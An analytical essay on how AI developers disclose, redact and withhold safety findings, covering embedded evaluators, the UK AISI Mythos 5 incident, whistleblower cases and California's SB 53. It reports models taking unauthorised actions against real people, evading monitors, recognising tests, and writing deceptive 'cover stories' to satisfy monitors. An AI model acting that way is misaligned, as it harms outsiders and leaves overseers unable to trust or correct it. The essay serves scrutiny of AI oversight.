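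Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work and notes a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company.

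OpenAI's assessors have less freedom than an employee to follow an unexpected lead. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A list of approved contacts could easily leave out people like the team that noticed warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

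Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumour but also gives it some control over evidence from its own staff. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

Transluce accepted a more serious restriction by agreeing not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about those models, and Transluce will be able to examine at least one. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the managers responsible for the model will read them, but the public won't. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

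OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its principles for assessors included time to fix problems first, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, but it also lets a company launch a model before the public reads about its faults. Outsiders can't easily tell which purpose a particular delay serves.

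OpenAI told NPR in reply to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Anthropic has also acknowledged the lack of standards. Both companies are working out new arrangements, so a limited pilot isn't proof of bad faith. Still, Altman had promised employee-like access without mentioning a pilot, and OpenAI gave narrower access. Transluce planned to start its pilot only in early December and follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, when OpenAI would have a chance to provide the access Altman promised.

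### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

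METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. A company whose AI speeds up its research may have less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour.

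Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," which is close to the motive for secrecy in Ding's model. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

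The report therefore lets readers rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR doesn't sell the models. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but can't do so without seeing it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report, but suggested that Congress subpoena the company to see the rest.

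METR began this work two months before Anthropic announced its October terms. In the published report, METR describes Anthropic's right as covering "any non-public information", which is much broader than "narrow" suggests. The case is therefore an imperfect test of those terms. But it does show that redactions with a limited purpose can still remove most of the important evidence, because nearly any detail about how a leading company makes progress could help a rival.

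METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. In the August risk report that Anthropic released to the public, it described a large gain in research speed from AI but said the pace had not yet doubled. Its central estimate, which appeared in a private version of the report, was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

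Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate, so it was not a lie, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Members of the public who read the August report would have had little reason to suspect this.

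The account Anthropic published was fairly clearly more reassuring than the one it held privately. To Anthropic's credit, it gave METR the private version and evidently did not redact the comparison, though it had the right to.

### The UK institute and the Mythos 5 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models that companies submit to it. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute published its first report on the incident on 4 August.

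Anthropic then released its next model in the series, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported on 9 September that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. OpenAI reportedly might do the same. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

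The order of events fits the worry that a company will stop cooperating with a tester that embarrasses it, but it fits a more innocent explanation equally well. The institute's own testing environment had just let a model act on the open internet, and a developer could reasonably hesitate to send the institute a more advanced model until it had improved its security.

Later events make a complete break look unlikely. By 23 October the institute had published results for Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using access to both models' full chains of thought. Anthropic had also worked closely with the institute on the July incident. A small group of researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, and the institute was sharing them with METR for another independent review. But results that arrive weeks after a release can't influence the decision to release, so this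 access was less valuable than a test beforehand would have been.

The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations of the incident on the same day, so readers can see what an outsider added. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also pointed out that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models were off.

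*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's report, examines whether Mythos 5 might have made an honest mistake, since it had described the people it was targeting during the incident as simulated. The researchers replayed the situation in a simulation and added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued in every sample, even though it usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. An honest mistake therefore doesn't explain the behaviour well.

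The institute could also compare different companies' models, which a developer would find difficult because rivals don't normally share raw chains of thought. It tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each attempted the most serious unauthorised step.

| Model | Developer | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
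| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

A company could advertise the fall from 60 percent to 0.3 percent between Mythos 5 and its successor. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the fall may not reflect better behaviour, because Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to recognise that they were in an alignment test. Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. A developer selling a new model has less reason than an outside tester to stress these doubts.

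The institute suspected that training had favoured completing tasks over respecting boundaries, but its access did not include the information about training needed to confirm this. Only a company, or an assessor with access similar to an employee's, could investigate that cause properly.

Preparing records for outside testers can uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. While assembling records for METR in August, it found transcripts that the search had missed, including one fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the new case and described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no others as severe. Without METR's request, Anthropic might not have found or disclosed the fourth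 incident.

### Access that a company can withdraw

Critics doubt that testers can hold a company to account when they are there by its invitation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the task and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

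However, companies are accepting scrutiny that no law demands. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for falling short of Altman's promise, but welcomes its pilots because nobody was forcing the company to do anything. No law required the pilots, but there was political pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI had both pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

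So far, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have punished METR for its findings, so the record supports the critics less than they might expect. METR published a harsh review of Anthropic's evidence in May, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access in August. OpenAI invited METR back in November, less than three months after METR had reported on the Hugging Face intrusion. The decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute comes closest to a counterexample, but the reason for it is unclear.

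None of these findings was very damaging, however. METR agreed both times that the catastrophic risk Anthropic had assessed was low, and the institute's October report concerned a model that Anthropic had already replaced. Voluntary access would be harder to maintain if an assessor concluded, shortly before a major launch, that the model was too dangerous to release. The company could then lose billions of dollars, and ending the assessor's access would be one of the cheaper ways to avoid that loss. An auditor with access guaranteed by law would be in a stronger position.

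A company may be able to influence what an assessor publishes without withdrawing access. METR took no money from Anthropic, but it knows it can't do this kind of work without the company's cooperation. Any assessor in this position has a reason to soften criticism or avoid subjects the company dislikes, and readers would struggle to detect either. OpenAI also approves Transluce's embedded staff in advance and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access.

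Transluce's right to publish those requests and OpenAI's answers is a partial remedy. If OpenAI refuses Transluce's request for an internal model's records, the public will at least know which records to ask about.

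## What insiders say, and what stops them saying it

Employees don't have to ask for records that they wrote themselves. At the hypothetical Northmoor, whoever ran the sixth biological test knows that the system card left it out, and could tell the public without waiting for an assessor to find it. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relies on this kind of disclosure when it asks companies to let employees speak.

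Insider testimony has weaknesses that a test record doesn't. People who speak publicly tend to be the most worried or aggrieved, while satisfied colleagues have little reason to speak up. Those who do speak often can't show documents, because taking them would breach a contract and perhaps the law. An insider who calls a company dangerous may not be accusing it of hiding the danger, and only an accusation of hiding it bears directly on disclosure.

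### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, mainly on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced on the online forum LessWrong that he had resigned because he feared the company was neglecting safety. On 11 May he added that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising OpenAI. His refusal put at risk shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. The press estimated their value at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers.

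Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Departing employees who signed promised never to criticise OpenAI publicly, do anything that might damage its finances or reputation, or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or later broke the agreement risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned). OpenAI had apparently used such terms since 2017.

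Companies often pay departing staff to promise not to criticise them. OpenAI instead threatened to take back what people had already earned, which made refusing far more expensive than giving up a severance payment. Kokotajlo refused, risking most of his family's wealth to keep the option of criticising the company later. He wrote that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say, and he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

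OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's article, and the next day Altman wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. OpenAI then told former staff that it had never cancelled any. It promised to drop the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and to release people who had signed them, unless the terms bound both sides. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity, but Vox reported that he and other senior leaders had known about it and approved it.

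More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreements, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites. Five have said publicly that OpenAI released them from the agreements. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 that the agreements broke federal law, but the commission has not announced any action.

Anthropic, which presents itself as the more safety-minded company, also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. After people began discussing the terms publicly in July 2024, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the existing ones.

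Publicity worked well here, but for about seven years before that, outsiders did not know there was anything to publicise. The companies' promises also did not change the law, so another developer could have offered its staff the same contract.

### How contracts keep a finding secret

A confidentiality agreement would stop Northmoor's employee from describing the sixth test. A non-disparagement agreement would go further and stop a former employee from saying "I wouldn't trust that system card", which reveals nothing confidential but might prompt a journalist or customer to ask questions.

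Requiring people to hide the agreement itself also made their silence misleading. Before May 2024, an outsider who noticed that former OpenAI staff rarely criticised the company might reasonably have been reassured.

Suppose twenty people know that a company has suppressed a result, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one of them will is 64 percent. If a threat to their shares cuts each person's chance to 0.5 percent, the chance that the result comes out falls to about 10 percent. Silence is therefore fairly good evidence that nothing was suppressed, but almost useless as evidence if employees face such a threat. Real employees also watch what happens to the first colleague who speaks, so their decisions aren't independent, and one punishment, or one successful refusal like Kokotajlo's, can affect many of them at once.

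Speaking out hasn't ended the careers of the letter's named signatories. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work at Anthropic. But they warned about risk in general without revealing a confidential result, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to someone who revealed one.

### Resignations and anonymous warnings in 2026

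On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He was a researcher in pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

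Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He said that researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. In making these claims about danger and who should decide to run the risk, he did not accuse either company of hiding a finding.

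Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Hubinger wrote this while Anthropic was preparing to go public, when a company has a strong reason to want reassuring statements from its senior staff. This is good evidence that Anthropic's employees can discuss the overall risk candidly. But it was a personal estimate, not the company's official risk level, and readers can't check it as they could a published test of a safeguard.

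David Robinson was much better placed than Coxon to know what a company had left out of its reports. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team and was responsible for the safety reports behind 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought it needed as it hurried between launches. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI, according to *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*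 (Simon, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's criticisms in these reports concern carelessness. He does not accuse OpenAI of leaving findings out of its safety reports, and he describes his former colleagues as people who "try to make good choices". This is modest evidence against the idea that the company routinely suppressed results, because he would probably have known and had a large audience to tell. But he would also have been criticising his own work, and may still owe the company confidentiality.

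Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, found Robinson more credible because he came from outside Silicon Valley and was sceptical of predictions of catastrophe when he joined OpenAI in 2023. But Marshall also wondered whether Robinson had absorbed the company's assumptions during his three years there. Robinson's team had the job of turning what the technical staff knew into documents for outsiders. He was neither a programmer nor a data scientist, which matters more when he judges the danger than when he judges the documents, although he could report only what the technical staff told him.

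On 24 November a larger group spoke anonymously. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

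Most of this is again about danger, but some of it concerns facts the public had not been given. OpenAI had already published that Astra could evade its monitors when testers told it to. The sources went further, saying that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning entirely or writing a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy whoever was monitoring them. The public knew such models existed because an Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it learned about these test results from anonymous sources.

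An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve its security. As Mills reports their replies, neither company disputed the account of the tests or gave any results.

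The companies may not have finished studying these models. But some employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, in which case the companies might never publish system cards for them.

Anonymity makes this testimony hard to weigh. Readers can't tell how many sources work at each company, how many saw the tests themselves or what each hoped to gain from an internal argument. Two dozen people agreeing is better evidence than one person's account, but their agreement counts for less if several of them heard about the same test from the same colleague.

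### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, alleging that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, citing the Wall Street Journal). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. He had also investigated the cause of an unflattering finding in OpenAI's launch summary, that Astra-class models were harder to monitor.

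Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

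Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling. A company that lets assessors in needs rules about what its staff can share with them, and an employee could break those rules with good intentions. The researchers' other complaint doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that everyone at the company was "left guessing where the line is". Employees who don't know where the line is will probably share less than the rules allow.

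OpenAI later restricted Apollo Research's contact with unapproved employees. This at least makes one rule clearer, but it also limits what an employee can do alone.

Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the dismissals show that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That goes a little too far, since Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI did, but it is closer to the truth for incidents with no outside victim. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

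Some evidence also suggests a more open culture. The three researchers wrote that OpenAI had encouraged them to disagree openly until the week of their dismissal, and that 394 of its employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. But signing a petition is much safer than revealing a test result, especially when hundreds of colleagues also sign.

### Whistleblowing policies

The Future of Life Institute included sixteen questions about whistleblowing in the company survey for its July 2026 index. Three of the four indicators behind the index's governance and accountability grade also cover whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who report problems. The table shows that grade beside a narrower score from the previous edition, as AIWI reports it, for whether a company states that non-disclosure and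 non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing.

| Company | Governance and accountability, July 2026 | Statement that agreements can't block whistleblowing, previous edition (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 10 |
| OpenAI | C | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 7 |
| Meta | D+ | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0 |
| Z.ai | F | 0 |
| xAI | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 |
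| Mistral | F | Not included |

Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the Future of Life Institute said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to speak will probably learn more from how the company treated the last person who spoke out than from its written policy. In its index, the institute also told Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai to establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy, because it found no clear reporting channel at any of them.

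OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The company prohibits retaliation and acknowledges that employees can report to government agencies. AIWI objects that this protection may be voluntary rather than legally binding. It also objects that the people who handle complaints may not be clearly separate from the company's lawyers, personnel department and executives, which means the company could be judging complaints against itself.

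### Protection in law

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but a developer can take a serious risk without breaking any law. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger and from using contracts to prevent such reports.

Three limits decide who benefits:

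- The employee's job must include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act.
- The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

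Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what they have done about a report. If the employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The cases of 2026 suggest that the narrower eligibility matters. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably would not have qualified. Engineers like those at Northmoor who saw a model switch off a monitor might not qualify either if managing such risks was someone else's job.

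Even employees who qualify have no protection under these provisions for writing an essay, posting online or talking to a journalist. The three OpenAI researchers probably had jobs that qualified, but METR isn't one of the recipients the law lists. SB 53 therefore makes it safer for some employees to inform the state but does much less to help the public hear from them directly. Limiting protection to the listed recipients is reasonable for details that would help an attacker.

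Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. According to AIWI, the bill would make restrictive non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against people who report AI risks in good faith, let them take their cases to open court instead of private arbitration, and entitle them to double back pay.

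### What witnesses can establish about withholding

OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 are the clearest case here of insiders exposing something a company had hidden. The insiders could do so because a contract has exact terms that a journalist can report, and OpenAI soon confirmed the terms by withdrawing them. But they exposed a restriction on staff, not the result of a safety test.

The named witnesses of 2026 give little direct evidence that companies suppress results. They give even less about selective disclosure, which employees may regard as ordinary editing. By comparing two documents, METR noticed that Anthropic's public estimate of its research speedup was more reassuring than its private one. A former employee would have struggled to show this convincingly from memory.

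Testimony also cannot show how often companies withhold findings, because nobody knows how many employees had something to reveal and kept quiet. It is most useful when it gives an assessor or regulator something specific to check. For example, someone with access to the raw chains of thought could check the claim about models writing cover stories. But under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce could confirm that claim about an internal-only model and still not be free to tell the public.

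## What happened when disclosure became law

Companies decide what their assessors can publish and, to a large extent, what their employees can say. But since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to disclose certain information. The law offers a rough test of the signatories' claim. If companies had already been sharing everything important, it should have changed very little.

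California's SB 53 is milder than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and created a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026). After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended "trust but verify". In July 2025 legislators amended SB 53 to require AI developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed the requirement before passing the bill, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes him in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which argues for a stronger national law.

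### Duties, redactions and penalties

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers". The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The act covers catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control.

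| What the developer must disclose | Who must do it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, reviewed every year | Large developers | The public |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Large developers | The public |
| Summaries of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
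| Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |

Developers must release the public reports no later than the model, and a system card containing the required information is enough. The two kinds of confidential report are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out a good deal to avoid identifying them.

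A framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use. The act doesn't set the thresholds or specify which tests a company should run, but it requires the company to follow its framework and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

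Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest how much a company could remove as a trade secret.

Only the state attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest of these developers, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

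If the hypothetical Northmoor were a large developer, publishing Tern's card two months late would clearly violate the act. Omitting the sixth biological test probably would too, because the act requires a summary of results and forbids misleading statements, but the attorney general would first have to discover that the test existed. The card's vague mention of outside experts might well comply, since a company need only summarise the extent of their involvement. Northmoor would have to report the night when Tern switched off its monitor only if the model had used deception and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and that report would go to the state, not to Tern's customers.

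### What companies published afterwards

In July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described model cards as voluntary and inconsistent and found that no major developer published risk assessments of its internal models.

The most obvious change since then is a new kind of document, the compliance framework. Anthropic published one on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major developer to set out its plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework describes how the company evaluates the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear harm and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. Anthropic had maintained a public, voluntary framework since 2023 and had endorsed SB 53, so the law probably changed its behaviour less than most companies'.

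OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026. It sorts models into three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model in the middle tier for loss of control can match a human expert on complex projects and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group. California's law therefore seems to have led OpenAI to describe an important danger that its voluntary policy had left out. OpenAI also wrote the document to satisfy European rules, so California's law wasn't the only cause.

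Some of the law's effects are hidden from the public by design. California now receives regular summaries of the risk from internal use. No earlier law required American developers to give a state that much, but outsiders can't judge whether the summaries are any good.

It's harder to tell whether SB 53 has led companies to publish system cards more promptly. OpenAI and Anthropic usually published theirs at launch anyway. Google, which published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card late, would be a better test, but the law may not cover its less clear-cut releases of 2026. SB 53 requires a new report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and each company's framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the Deep Think update could be exempt. Early access for a limited group, such as Google arranged for Gemini 4 Argon, also doesn't count as deployment if its main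 purpose was to evaluate the model.

Many of the most revealing disclosures of 2026, such as OpenAI's pages on monitoring Astra and Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview, went beyond the summaries that SB 53 requires. This is evidence that companies will disclose voluntarily. But the companies knew that the attorney general could punish a misleading summary, and publishing more detail is one way to avoid misleading readers.

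A before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes in the same months. Models became much more dangerous, which gave companies more to report and made silence harder to defend. According to CSIS, the release of Mythos Preview led the White House to consider reviewing models before launch, but its June order kept the arrangement voluntary. The federal government's testing centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. New York had passed its own law, European duties were taking effect, and the July intrusion at Hugging Face alarmed the public. Companies may also have changed their behaviour before January because they knew the law was coming.

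Nor does anyone outside the companies know what they withheld in 2025, so nobody can calculate how much of it the law brought out.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had broken the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework called for at that rating. These were safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

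According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had intended to require the extra safeguards only when a High rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability in its tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

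The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The critics have the stronger argument about procedure. OpenAI explained its interpretation of the rule in the same safety report it used to show compliance, so no outsider could have held it to that interpretation beforehand. It is less certain that the release broke the law. A company can follow a framework that is badly worded, and OpenAI did disclose how it was interpreting the text. The act's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow a framework, so sincerity alone wouldn't be a complete defence. The attorney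 general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time of violations under the new Frontier Governance Framework. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations and stressed the lack of any loss-of-control assessment, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment.

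OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. It had published assessments of these models under that framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity.

That answer works fairly well for cyberattacks. The newer framework's description of its top cyber tier closely matches the older one's definition of Critical, so readers of Astra's system card lost little when OpenAI left out the tier. The answer works much less well for loss of control, which has no equivalent rating in the Preparedness Framework.

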